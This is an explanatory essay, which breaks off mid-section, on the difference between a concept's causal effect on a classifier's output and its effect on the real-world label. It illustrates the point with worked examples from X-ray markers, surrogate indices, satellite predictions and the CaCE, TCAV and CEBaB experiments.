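# A concept's effect on a classifier and its effect on the real-world label

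## What does it mean for a concept to affect a classifier, or to affect the label?

A classifier is a program that reads an input, such as a photograph or a job application, and returns a score for each possible answer. Engineers fit it to a large set of past inputs whose labels they already have. The label is the real-world outcome or recorded judgement that the classifier is meant to predict. People usually describe inputs by properties they understand, such as a cough, a hair colour, good food or the applicant's sex, rather than by pixels or characters. Researchers call these properties concepts, and they often explain a classifier by reporting how much a concept matters. This can mean that changing the concept may change the classifier's output, or that changing it may change the real-world outcome, and either can happen without the other.

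For example, a chest X-ray usually carries a small marker, often just a letter, that shows which side of the patient is which. Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from X-rays, taking the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. The markers in the two collections differed in style. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) trained classifiers the same way, then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output significantly less, so the classifiers were responding to the marker and not just to the image being altered.

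The letter marker on an X-ray has a measurable effect on the COVID-19 classifiers but no effect on whether the patient has COVID-19. Those classifiers are six years old, but newer ones can behave the same way. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), artificially changing the camera view changed the predictions of a classifier for effusion (fluid around the lungs) more often when view and disease were more strongly correlated in its training data.

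### From the world to the score

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, as distinct from the method of estimating it. Both estimands in the X-ray case are causal, and causal estimands are usually described with a structural causal model, which is a list of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes plus some random noise. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

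An intervention, written do(C=c), sets concept C to the value c by replacing the equation that normally produces C and leaving the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting cases in which C already equals c, because those cases also tend to have whatever usually accompanies C. For example, if the hospitals in a city with an outbreak all use one style of marker, patients with that marker will be sicker on average. The city is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

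In the causal graph for a classifier, concepts and noise together produce the input X. For an X-ray, the concepts include the state of the lungs, the position of the body and the marker on the plate. The classifier f takes X and returns f(X). *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) points out that once f is trained and fixed, the concepts can affect the output only through the input. Anyone who has the model can compute the step from input to output by running it, but the step from concepts to input happens in the world and is usually poorly understood.

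In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the label Y with the prediction, because the input always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to treat the input as a cause of the true attribute. Y may cause a concept, as a disease causes a cough, or be an effect of one, as good food causes a diner's good rating. Y and the concept may also share a common cause without either causing the other, like the infection and the marker in the outbreak city.

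### Two effects and two associations

For a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), with E standing for the average, the two estimands are:

- Model effect: E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)]
- Label effect: E[Y | do(C=1)] − E[Y | do(C=0)]

The label effect is the much older idea. Statisticians call it the average treatment effect, and a randomized drug trial estimates one. Goyal and colleagues were the first to define the model effect, which they called the causal concept effect (CaCE). In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) extended it from images to text and defined both effects. They note that causal models are typically used to understand real-world outcomes, whereas here the outcome is the classifier's decision. Their version of the model effect adds up the absolute changes over all the classes, so it has no sign. It would be the same for a classifier that marks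 a review down for good food and one that marks it up by the same amount.

Take the do away and two other quantities appear:

- Association of C with the output: E[f(X) | C=1] − E[f(X) | C=0]
- Association of C with the label: E[Y | C=1] − E[Y | C=0]

Neither association requires an intervention to measure. One sorts the cases by whether the concept is present, averages the classifier's output or the label in each group, and subtracts. This is easy, and audits and explanation tools often report associations when their readers want effects. Goyal and colleagues criticize many explanation methods for relying solely on correlations. In their example, cars and bicycles tend to appear together in a set of photographs, with a correlation of 0.8. A good bicycle classifier may ignore cars completely, so that editing them out leaves its output almost unchanged, but its average bicycle score will still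 be higher for pictures with cars.

A hypothetical example shows how much the four quantities can differ. Two hospitals each supply half of a set of X-rays. The first is in the outbreak city, where 80% of patients have the disease, and uses a square marker. The second is in a city where 20% have it, and uses a round marker. Every patient with the disease has cloudy lungs, and no other patient does. The classifier's score is 0.1, plus 0.3 if the lungs are cloudy, plus 0.5 if the marker is square.

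Let C be "the marker is square". The label effect is 0, because swapping markers does not change who is infected. The model effect is 0.5. The association of C with the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average score is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84 at the first hospital and 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the second, so the association of C with the output is 0.68. Of these four quantities, only the model effect measures how much the marker changes the classifier's output.

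If we replace the classifier with a better one that ignores the marker and scores 0.1, plus 0.8 if the lungs are cloudy, the model effect falls to 0, but the association with the output is still 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An auditor who compared average scores would report a large marker effect in a classifier that never uses the marker. Changing the classifier doesn't change the label effect or the association with the label, because f appears in neither formula.

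### Why the model effect depends on the world

The model effect depends on how inputs are made as well as on the classifier, so Goyal and colleagues write its formula with a subscript, E_g, where g is the process that turns concepts into inputs. The intervention happens in the world that makes the input, and the classifier receives only the result. Their example is again a street scene. One could take g to be whatever natural process puts cars into photographs, which is very complicated, or the act of pasting one fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. "Adding a car" means something different in each case, and the same classifier may respond differently.

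A concept's effect on a classifier also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a third classifier adds 0.5 for a square marker only when the lungs are also cloudy. The marker's model effect is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 among the outbreak city's patients and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 among the other city's, even though the classifier is the same. If we report that "the marker's effect is 0.4", we therefore also need to specify which patients we mean and how the image was changed.

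### Edit and propagated interventions

Concepts can cause other concepts, so there are two ways to intervene on one. An edit intervention changes the concept's expression in the input and holds every other concept fixed. A propagated intervention changes the concept itself and lets everything it causes change too, before the input is generated.

Goyal and colleagues define changing a concept as drawing values for all the concepts, then overwriting one and keeping the rest. They acknowledge that this may fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. *RoentMod* (2025) is a tool for making this type of edit to X-rays. It adds a disease finding to an existing image and is designed to leave the rest unchanged. In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite real restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food, and keep everything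 else constant. Other crowdworkers then rated the original and rewritten texts, so each pair gives both a change in the classifier's output and a change in the label.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead propagates a change in one concept to the concepts it influences. In its synthetic world of job applicants, gender influences education and work experience, and it influences the applicant's quality label only through intermediate concepts like these. To change an applicant's gender, *LIBERTy* keeps that applicant's random noise, recomputes everything downstream of gender, and has a language model write the new personal statement from the updated values.

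Both procedures are called CaCE in the literature, and they can give very different numbers. The choice between them matters just as much for the label effect. In the applicant world, an edit that changes gender but holds education, experience and the other intermediate concepts fixed doesn't change the label, so the label effect is zero, whereas the propagated label effect may not be. Both figures are valid, but the edit measures the effect of the word "woman" in an otherwise identical application, while the propagated intervention measures the effect of being a woman, including any effect on schooling and career. Comparing the model effect with the label effect makes sense only if both use the same intervention.

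### Four cases

Each effect can be zero or not, which gives four combinations, and all of them are ordinary.

Good food in a restaurant review normally has both effects. The diner gives a better rating, and a classifier that predicts ratings from the text returns a higher score. The X-ray marker has a model effect but no label effect. A flooded cellar has a label effect but no model effect when a classifier sorts houses into price bands from photographs of the front. It lowers the sale price considerably but doesn't show in the photographs, so the classifier's output doesn't change. Whether the sender typed an email at a desk or on a train affects neither the spam filter's score nor whether the email is spam.

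Zero here means zero on average, so a concept can still have an effect in individual cases. If a square marker raised the score by 0.3 for women and lowered it by 0.3 for men, and half the patients were women and half were men, the model effect would be zero even though the classifier used the marker on every X-ray. Abraham and colleagues and Toker and colleagues also define an individual effect, which compares the output for one input with the output for the altered version of that input. Averages can also hide the opposite type of disagreement, in which two effects are both non-zero but differ in size or even in sign.

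### Anticausal tasks

In an anticausal task, the label causes the features that the classifier uses to predict it. The term comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), where the example is handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention drives the hand movements that produce the image. The class "7" therefore causes the pixels, and the classifier infers the cause from its effect. Diagnosis has the same structure, and Toker and colleagues built one of their datasets that way. The disease determines the symptoms, which then go into a post on a medical forum.

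If a concept C is an effect of the label Y, its label effect is zero, and no data is needed to show this. The intervention do(C=c) deletes only the equation for C, and C does not appear in the equation for Y or for anything upstream of Y. The intervention therefore leaves Y unchanged, so E[Y | do(C=1)] and E[Y | do(C=0)] both equal E[Y], and their difference is zero. For example, lowering a fever with paracetamol does not cure the flu that caused it.

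Like the X-ray marker, fever therefore affects the model but not the label. But a flu classifier should respond to fever, so a gap between the two effects is not by itself evidence of a fault.

The argument covers only concepts that the label affects, such as symptoms. A patient's forum post that mostly describes symptoms may also mention thirty years of smoking. Smoking causes lung disease, so its effect on the label can be large.

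Whether a concept affects the label also depends on what the label records. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts common language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. It counts a task as causal, with the text as the cause, when someone assigned the label after reading the text. Some tasks can go either way, depending on how the data were produced, and so can X-rays. In one of the collections that DeGrave and colleagues used, the COVID-19 labels came from laboratory tests, and in one check they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. An artificial cloud on the image has no effect on the laboratory label, because the infection came before the X-ray. It may well affect the radiologist's label, since the radiologist would have seen the cloud and noted it.

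## When are the two effects equal?

When the model effect and the label effect use the same intervention, they differ only in whether we then average the classifier's output f(X) or the label Y. With a little algebra, we can split the gap between them into a part that depends on the classifier and a part that depends only on the world.

### Splitting the gap

The algebra needs two more functions. Each takes an input x and returns an average label:

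- m(x) = E[Y | X=x], the average label among cases with input x in ordinary data
- u_c(x) = E[Y | X=x, do(C=c)], the average label among cases with input x after somebody has set C to c for everyone

An ideal classifier trained on unlimited ordinary data would learn m. When someone has set the concept from outside, the correct rule is u_c, which may differ from m.

Start with one value of c. If we average the label within each group of cases that share an input, and then average over the groups, we get the average label overall:

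E[Y | do(C=c)] = E[u_c(X) | do(C=c)]

Subtract this from the average output under the same intervention:

E[f(X) | do(C=c)] − E[Y | do(C=c)] = E[f(X) − u_c(X) | do(C=c)]

Adding m(X) on the right and taking it away again changes nothing, so the right-hand side equals:

E[f(X) − m(X) | do(C=c)] + E[m(X) − u_c(X) | do(C=c)]

This is true for c=1 and for c=0. Subtracting the c=0 version from the c=1 version leaves the model effect minus the label effect on the left, and two contrasts on the right:

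Model effect − label effect = misfit + broken link, where

- misfit = E[f(X) − m(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) − m(X) | do(C=0)]
- broken link = E[m(X) − u_1(X) | do(C=1)] − E[m(X) − u_0(X) | do(C=0)]

The derivation is simple and makes no assumption about the causal graph or the type of classifier, but it requires m(x) to exist for every input that the intervention produces. Suppose that in some collection of X-rays, no image with badly clouded lungs has a round marker. If we paste a round marker onto such an image, we have no ordinary data for estimating the average label, so the classifier's output is a guess.

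The two effects are equal if f matches m on the inputs that the intervention produces, and if the intervention preserves the link from input to label, so that m matches u_c on those inputs. Neither condition is necessary. For example, a classifier whose output is 0.1 too high on every input has no misfit, because the error is the same under do(C=1) and do(C=0) and cancels. Even if the errors don't cancel, the misfit is at most 0.1 in either direction when f is always within 0.05 of m on the relevant inputs.

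### A marker and a genuine sign

Suppose half of all patients have a disease (Y=1). An X-ray may show a sign S, such as cloudy lungs, and a marker C. The disease causes S, which equals Y with probability 0.8. C equals Y with probability 0.9, but only because sicker patients happen to go to hospitals that use the marker. Among patients with the same Y, S and C are independent. Changing the marker doesn't change whether a patient has the disease, so its label effect is 0.

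The best classifier that uses both S and C returns the probability of disease given their values. Among patients with the disease, a fraction 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 have both the sign and the marker. Among patients without it, the fraction is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The two groups are the same size, so the probability of disease given both is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.973. The same method gives the probabilities for the other three combinations.

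| Sign S | Marker C | Share of ordinary cases | Output of the classifier on S and C | Output of the classifier on S only | Share with the disease if the marker is set from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.973 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 0.308 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 0.692 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Setting C=1 gives every patient the marker but does not change the sign, so half the patients still have the sign. The average output is (0.973 + 0.692) / 2, or about 0.833. With C=0, it is (0.308 + 0.027) / 2, or about 0.167. The model effect of the marker is therefore about 0.665, although the marker has no effect on the disease.

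The marker's association with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its association with the output is also 0.8, because this classifier is right on average both among patients with the marker and among those without it. An auditor who compared the two associations would therefore not detect the gap of 0.665 between the two effects.

The classifier on S and C is identical to m, so its misfit is zero and the whole gap comes from the broken link. Once the marker is set from outside, it carries no information about who is ill, and the correct probability depends only on the sign, as the last column of the table shows. For a patient with the marker and no sign, the classifier still returns 0.692, but only 20% of such patients have the disease. Under do(C=1), the classifier's output is too high by 0.173 for patients with the sign and by 0.492 for patients without it, an average of about 0.333. Under do(C=0),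 it is too low by the same amount on average. The gap of 0.665 is the difference between these two signed errors.

Another classifier uses only the sign, returning 0.8 when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent. Changing the marker doesn't change the output, so the marker's model effect is 0, the same as its label effect. The average output still differs between patients with and without the marker. Of the patients with the marker, 74% have the sign, so their average output is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Of the patients without it, 26% have the sign, so their average is 0.356. The association between the marker and the output is the difference between these averages, about 0.29.

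The classifier that uses only S fits ordinary data worse than m does. Its misfit of −0.665 exactly cancels the broken link, because the classifier's outputs are the correct probabilities for a world in which somebody sets the marker from outside.

The two parts can also cancel by chance. Suppose the marker raises a classifier's output by 0.2 for the half of patients with the sign and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, so the model effect is 0. At a clinic where 75% of patients are ill, 65% of all patients will have the sign, so the marker's model effect becomes 0.65 × 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.06, while the label effect is still 0.

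In this example, a developer who compared the two classifiers' accuracy on ordinary data would choose the wrong one. Suppose that each classifier predicts disease whenever its output is above 0.5. The classifier on S and C then predicts disease exactly when the marker is present, because the sign is never strong enough to change its decision, and it is right in 90% of cases. The classifier on S only is right in 80%. If the hospitals then assign markers by coin flip, so that C is independent of Y, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, while the second's stays at 80%.

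Like fever in the flu example, the genuine sign also has a gap. Its label effect is 0, but its model effect on the S-only classifier is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If we removed every concept with a gap, this classifier would have no input left.

### Why high test accuracy secures neither condition

A test set contains inputs in their ordinary proportions, whereas the misfit averages over the inputs that the intervention produces. In the example, patients with the marker but without the sign make up 13% of ordinary cases and 50% of cases under do(C=1). A classifier can therefore be badly wrong about these patients without its test performance falling much.

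A classifier that misfits the probabilities may not lose any accuracy. For example, the classifier on S and C could be overconfident where the sign and the marker disagree, returning 0.99 instead of 0.692 and 0.01 instead of 0.308. Every output would stay on the same side of 0.5, so the decisions would not change and the accuracy would still be 90%. But the marker's model effect would rise from 0.665 to 0.963. The extra 0.298 is due entirely to misfit, which may come from too little data or from a training method that favours concepts that are easy to learn.

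A developer could find this error with a stricter test that checks calibration, for example whether about 99% of cases with an output of 0.99 have the disease. The overconfident classifier would fail, because only 69.2% of patients with the marker alone have the disease. But the original classifier on S and C would pass perfectly, and its gap is still 0.665.

No test on ordinary data can measure the gap between m and u_c, because f doesn't appear in its formula. More training data and a better architecture can bring f closer to m, but they can't bring m closer to u_c. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) assume that the classifier reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. They still need further conditions, such as having no consequences of the label among the inputs, to conclude from a feature's effect on the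 output that the feature directly causes the label.

### Where the link survives

Economists and medical researchers have long relied on a version of this equality. They often want to know a treatment's effect on outcomes that take years to observe, such as survival or lifetime earnings. So they measure early outcomes, called surrogates, and use older data to predict the late outcome from them. The treatment corresponds to the concept, the surrogates to the input, and the prediction to the classifier's output.

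*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average effect on the prediction equals the average effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as random once we account for the participants' background. Among people with the same surrogates and background, the treatment must be unrelated to the late outcome. And the surrogates must predict the late outcome in the new study as they did in the older data. The first assumption lets a study estimate the treatment's effects, and the other two make the effect on the prediction equal the effect on the late outcome. If those two fail, the method still estimates a causal effect, but on the prediction rather than the late outcome.

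Athey and colleagues also tested the equality on a case with a known answer. In the 1980s, California ran a programme called GAIN that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, found that it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They took 13,725 people from three other sites and fitted a regression that predicted nine-year employment from background characteristics and early employment, earnings and benefits. They then applied the regression to the people in Riverside.

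With only the first three months of outcomes as surrogates, the programme's effect on predicted employment was 1.1 points. With the first eighteen months, it was 6.1 points, close to the true effect of 6.4. The programme raised employment during those eighteen months by 11.7 points, so the close match wasn't due to similar short-term and long-term effects. This shows that the effects on predicted and actual employment can agree in practice when the input is rich enough. But this is only one programme, and Athey and colleagues suggest testing sets of surrogates across many studies before trusting them in a new study.

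The two effects can differ even when the input looks sensible. In one hypothetical example, an online shop predicts purchases from clicks on its advertisements. Past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in the product. The shop then switches to clickbait, which increases clicks and therefore predicted purchases, but not actual purchases.

A hidden common cause of the input and the label can also make the two effects differ. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates, and that the resulting estimates overstate the effect on the late outcome. The two effects can also have opposite signs, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a change to a product may raise short-term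 engagement but lower long-term retention.

Researchers usually turn to surrogates because no single dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the three central assumptions then have no testable implications, even when taken together. If the late outcome can be any number and the treatment can affect it without going through the surrogates, researchers cannot use the effect on the prediction to rule out any value of the true effect without further assumptions. If the outcome is yes-or-no, the true effect at least lies within a bounded range.

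### When the label produces the input

In the job programme, the input comes before the label, but for most medical images the label comes first because the disease produces the image. If a concept affects the disease, the model effect will usually be smaller than the label effect, even for an ideal classifier.

Suppose we train the classifier on S only in a population where half the people are ill, and a vaccine would reduce this to a quarter, so its label effect is −0.25. The vaccine changes the X-ray only by preventing the disease. The classifier's average output is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for people who are ill and 0.32 for people who are not. The overall average is 0.5 without the vaccine and 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.41 with it. The model effect is therefore −0.09, little more than a third of the label effect.

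If the classifier's only input is the sign, it is identical to m, so the misfit is zero. The vaccine doesn't change how the disease produces the sign, and 80% of ill people still have cloudy lungs. But it does change how likely someone with cloudy lungs is to have the disease. When half the population is ill, 80% of people with cloudy lungs have the disease. When a quarter is ill, only 57% do, but the classifier still returns 0.8.

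Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, prove this for a yes-or-no label with no background variables. If the treatment affects the input only through the label, and the label produces the input in the same way in both datasets, the model effect of an ideal predictor is the label effect multiplied by a number that is at least 0 and, unless the predictor is perfect, less than 1. In the vaccine example the number is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and dividing the model effect of −0.09 by 0.36 gives the true label effect of −0.25. If researchers also use background variables, the shrinkage can differ between groups, and the average effect may even change sign.

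Researchers often train a model to predict deforestation or poverty from satellite images, then report a policy's effect on the predictions. Rambachan and colleagues found this explicit two-step method in half of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes that leading general-interest economics journals published from 2015 to 2024. In a trial in India that paid farmers not to burn their crop residue, they estimate that the method understates the effect of the payments by 47%. That figure is relative to their own corrected estimate, so it depends on their assumption that burning changes the satellite images in the same way in both datasets.

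### Effects that the input does not show

Some concepts affect the label without changing the classifier's input. Suppose a classifier predicts from an X-ray taken on admission whether a patient will die within a month. A drug that doctors give the next day reduces deaths from 20% to 10%, so its label effect is −0.1. Its model effect is 0 for any classifier that reads only the X-ray, however accurate, because the X-ray was taken before the drug was given.

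In the decomposition, the misfit is zero because f − m has the same average under both interventions. The broken link is 0.1, which is the label effect with its sign reversed. Retraining the classifier on more X-rays wouldn't help. The developer would have to add information about the drug or its effect on the patient to the input.

A model's input often reflects only part of a concept's effect on the real-world label. Athey and colleagues mention smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings partly through social and other non-cognitive skills that test scores don't fully capture. A model that predicts earnings from test scores would then miss that part of the effect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the input in this way as common in practice.

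*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which the hidden effect could be positive or negative. The outcome is a patient characteristic X, plus the amount of treatment multiplied by its effect, plus noise. The predictor uses only X. The best prediction is X + 1 if past patients received an average treatment of 1 and its effect is +1, but also if the average was −1 (say, a dose below some reference level) and the effect is −1. The predictor is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and no amount of data on X and the outcome can distinguish them. In the paper's example, a decision-maker who doesn't know the historical average sees the prediction, wrongly concludes that the treatment isn't worth giving, and ends up with a worse expected outcome than if there had been no prediction.

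## What do experiments find when both effects are known?

With most real data, researchers can't compute either effect exactly, because they can't observe what would have happened if only one concept had been different. Some researchers have therefore built the inputs themselves or paid people to rewrite them. They can then change a concept, run the classifier on both versions, and find out what happens to the label.

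### Coloured bars

Each picture in Goyal and colleagues' simplest dataset shows a single bar. The bar's orientation (horizontal or vertical) determines the label, and its colour (red or green) is the concept. Changing the colour doesn't change the orientation, so the label effect of colour is exactly zero in every version of the dataset.

The versions differ in how strongly the bar's colour correlates with its orientation. In the mildest of the biased versions, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars are red. In the most extreme, the figures are 99% and 1%. The researchers trained a small neural network on each version. To measure the model effect directly, they switched the bar's colour in each test image, kept its position and width the same, and averaged the change in the network's output.

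The model effect was 0.00 at 60/40, 0.47 at 98/2 and 0.58 at 99/1, out of a maximum of 1. The paper also reports that at 90/10 the network still learned to ignore colour, given enough training data. So even a strong correlation between a concept and the label doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use the concept, although it is more likely to when counterexamples are very rare.

In the previous section's decomposition, the whole gap of 0.58 is misfit. Every picture shows which way the bar points, and that direction determines the label even if somebody has repainted the bar. The ideal classifier m therefore ignores colour and stays correct after the intervention, so the broken link is zero. In the example of the marker and the genuine sign, the whole gap was broken link and the misfit was zero.

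An accuracy test could easily miss this mismatch. Suppose the network trained at 99/1 is always right, and fully confident, about red horizontal bars and green vertical ones. A model effect of 0.58 then means it gives the wrong class an average score of 0.58 on the two rare combinations. If the test images have the same mix of colours as the training images, those combinations make up only 1% of them, so the network could get them all wrong and still be 99% accurate.

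### The mean difference and TCAV

Goyal and colleagues compared the true model effect with two measures that don't involve intervention. The first, which they call ConExp, is the association of the concept with the output, calculated as the average output for red bars minus the average output for green bars.

The other is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Been Kim, who also worked on the bars experiment, published it with colleagues in 2018. TCAV looks inside the network, where each image becomes a long list of numbers called activations. It has three steps:

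1. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The direction that best separates them becomes the concept's vector.
2. For each test image, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for a class.
3. Report the share of images for which the score would rise.

The table shows both measures beside the true effects, for the bars and for a second dataset described below. The column for association with the label is calculated from the percentages, assuming that the two classes are the same size.

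| Dataset | Share with the concept in each class | Association with the label | Label effect | Model effect | Mean difference in output | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
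| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

For the bars, the mean difference in output is always close to colour's association with the label, as we should expect from any accurate classifier. At 60/40, a network that classified orientation perfectly and did not use colour would still have a mean difference of 0.20. The measured 0.21 therefore reflects the association in the dataset, and would have been about the same if the network had used colour a little.

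TCAV did worse at 60/40, giving a score of 0.76 for a concept that had no effect. At 90/10, where the network also ignored colour, the score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably caused these errors. This could happen in TCAV's first step. If nearly all red bars are horizontal, a direction that separates red from green may also separate horizontal from vertical, and moving in that direction will change the output. When each colour was equally common in both classes, TCAV gave the correct score of zero.

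A TCAV score is also on a different scale from the model effect. It is the share of images whose output rises with the concept, regardless of how much it rises, so a concept that adds 0.001 to every output would get the same 1.0 as one that adds 0.5. A score of 0.76 therefore can't be read as an overestimate by exactly 0.76. But somebody who used TCAV to decide whether the network relies on colour would still get the wrong answer.

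Goyal and colleagues also estimated the model effect for cases where researchers can't change the bar's colour directly. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images, and used it to produce pairs of images that differed only in colour. At 99/1, the estimate was 0.59, compared with a true value of 0.58. A variant that started from a real test image and generated only the altered version gave 0.30, about half the true value, although it was meant to estimate the same effect.

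### Objects pasted into scenes

The scenes in the table are photographs of bathrooms and showers. Goyal and colleagues cut an object, such as a dog, out of another photograph and pasted it into some of these scenes, always at the same size and in the same place. The label is the type of room, which the pasted object doesn't change, so the label effect is again zero.

The model effect was 0.13 at 60/40 and 0.694 at 99/1. With bars, the same 60/40 split had produced no effect. The researchers had chosen the two types of room hardest to tell apart, because with easier pairs the classifier did not use the object and the model effect was zero.

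The choice of rooms also changes what the gap consists of. Some photographs of bathrooms and showers probably look so similar that the room alone doesn't determine the label. In ordinary data, the dog is useful evidence for labeling those photographs, so even the ideal classifier m would use it. Part of the 0.694 gap may therefore be a broken link that no amount of training data would remove. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is, because nobody knows m for these photographs.

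Both datasets are artificial, and each concept is a single visual change that the researchers controlled completely. They also tried a more natural case, a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into men and women, with blonde hair as the concept. Dyeing someone's hair doesn't change their sex, so the label effect is still zero. The researchers couldn't rephotograph the celebrities with different hair, so they used another image generator, StarGAN, to approximate the model effect. The estimate was 0.049 when 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training data were blonde, and 0.523 when the figures were 99% and 1%. This matches the pattern in the bar and scene results, but the accuracy of both estimates depends on the quality of StarGAN's edits.

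### Restaurant reviews

The label effect is zero in all of those experiments, so they can't show whether a classifier learns the correct size of a nonzero effect. The restaurant reviews in *CEBaB* make it possible to test this. The collection started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, and crowdworkers' edits brought it to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars, which serves as the label.

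Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model, on 1,755 texts to predict the ratings. They used at most one version of any review so that BERT couldn't learn the effects by comparing an original with its edit. The table gives the average change, in stars, when an aspect of the meal goes from negative to positive. BERT's figures are averages over five training runs.

| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT's predicted rating | Difference |
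|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | +0.06 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | +0.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | +0.34 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT "has captured the real-world effects". BERT's effects all have the correct sign, and they rank the four aspects in the same order as the human ratings do. The sizes also agree for food and noise, but BERT's effect is 45% too large for service and 37% too large for ambiance. Variation between training runs doesn't explain these gaps, because the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.04 stars.

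The agreement for food and noise also depends on how the review changes. When a review goes from complaining about the food to not mentioning it, the human ratings rise by 1.37 stars and BERT's by 1.00. When a review stops being positive about the noise level, the human ratings fall by 0.47 and BERT's by 0.23. BERT's effects are too small in these two cases and too large in others.

However, the gap for service is less certain than it looks. For any one review, the change from bad service to no mention of service, plus the change from no mention to good service, must equal the change from bad to good. In the human ratings, the two steps average 0.91 and 0.53 stars, which add up to 1.44, whereas the direct change averages 0.98. These totals can differ because each average comes from a different set of reviews. The choice of reviews can therefore evidently change the human figure by almost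 half a star, which is as large as the gap between BERT and the human ratings. The human averages pool every review in the collection, including those for training. If BERT's averages come from a different mix, that may explain part of the gap. A fair comparison would calculate both effects on the same pairs.

Even a perfect match between the averages would not show that BERT and the human raters respond to the same things. Suppose better food adds one star to a casual café's rating and three stars to an expensive restaurant's. If the two types were equally common, a classifier that added three stars for the café and one for the restaurant would have the same average effect of two stars, but its effect would be wrong for every review. Another classifier might only count enthusiastic words. If crowdworkers tend to use more of these words when they edit a review to make the food sound better,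 the classifier's average effect could match the human one even though it cannot tell food from service. A stricter test would compare the change in human rating with the change in BERT's output for each pair of reviews.

The "real-world" labels here are ratings from crowdworkers who read the text, not from the people who ate the meal. The label effect is therefore a real effect of the text on its readers, but it doesn't measure how much improving the service would please a diner.

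The edits are not perfect either. In one pair, a crowdworker made the ambiance negative by writing "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", while the version meant to leave out ambiance said that they loved it. The rating went from one star to five, and this change counts as an effect of ambiance. Such cases seem to be uncommon. For 99% of the edits, most of the crowdworkers who checked them agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. When two people made the same edit to the same review, the final ratings usually differed by no more than one star.

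Abraham and colleagues also tested the mean difference and TCAV on the reviews, this time as predictions of how BERT's output would change for each pair. One of their error measures depends only on the direction of the change across the five star ratings. Lower is better, and random guesses score 1.00. An adapted version of TCAV also scored 1.00, and the mean difference scored 0.72. A simple method did better, with 0.61. It finds a different original review whose food, service, ambiance and noise match those of the edited text, and uses BERT's output for that review in place of its output for the edited text. It does well because it holds the other three aspects roughly constant, unlike the mean difference.

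### Simulated nurses and job applicants

Toker and colleagues avoid the problem of imperfect human edits by writing down the causal equations themselves. One of their simulated worlds contains nurses, and the label records whether a nurse experiences no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. The equation for the label, with every concept coded as a small whole number, is:

violence = round(0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise)

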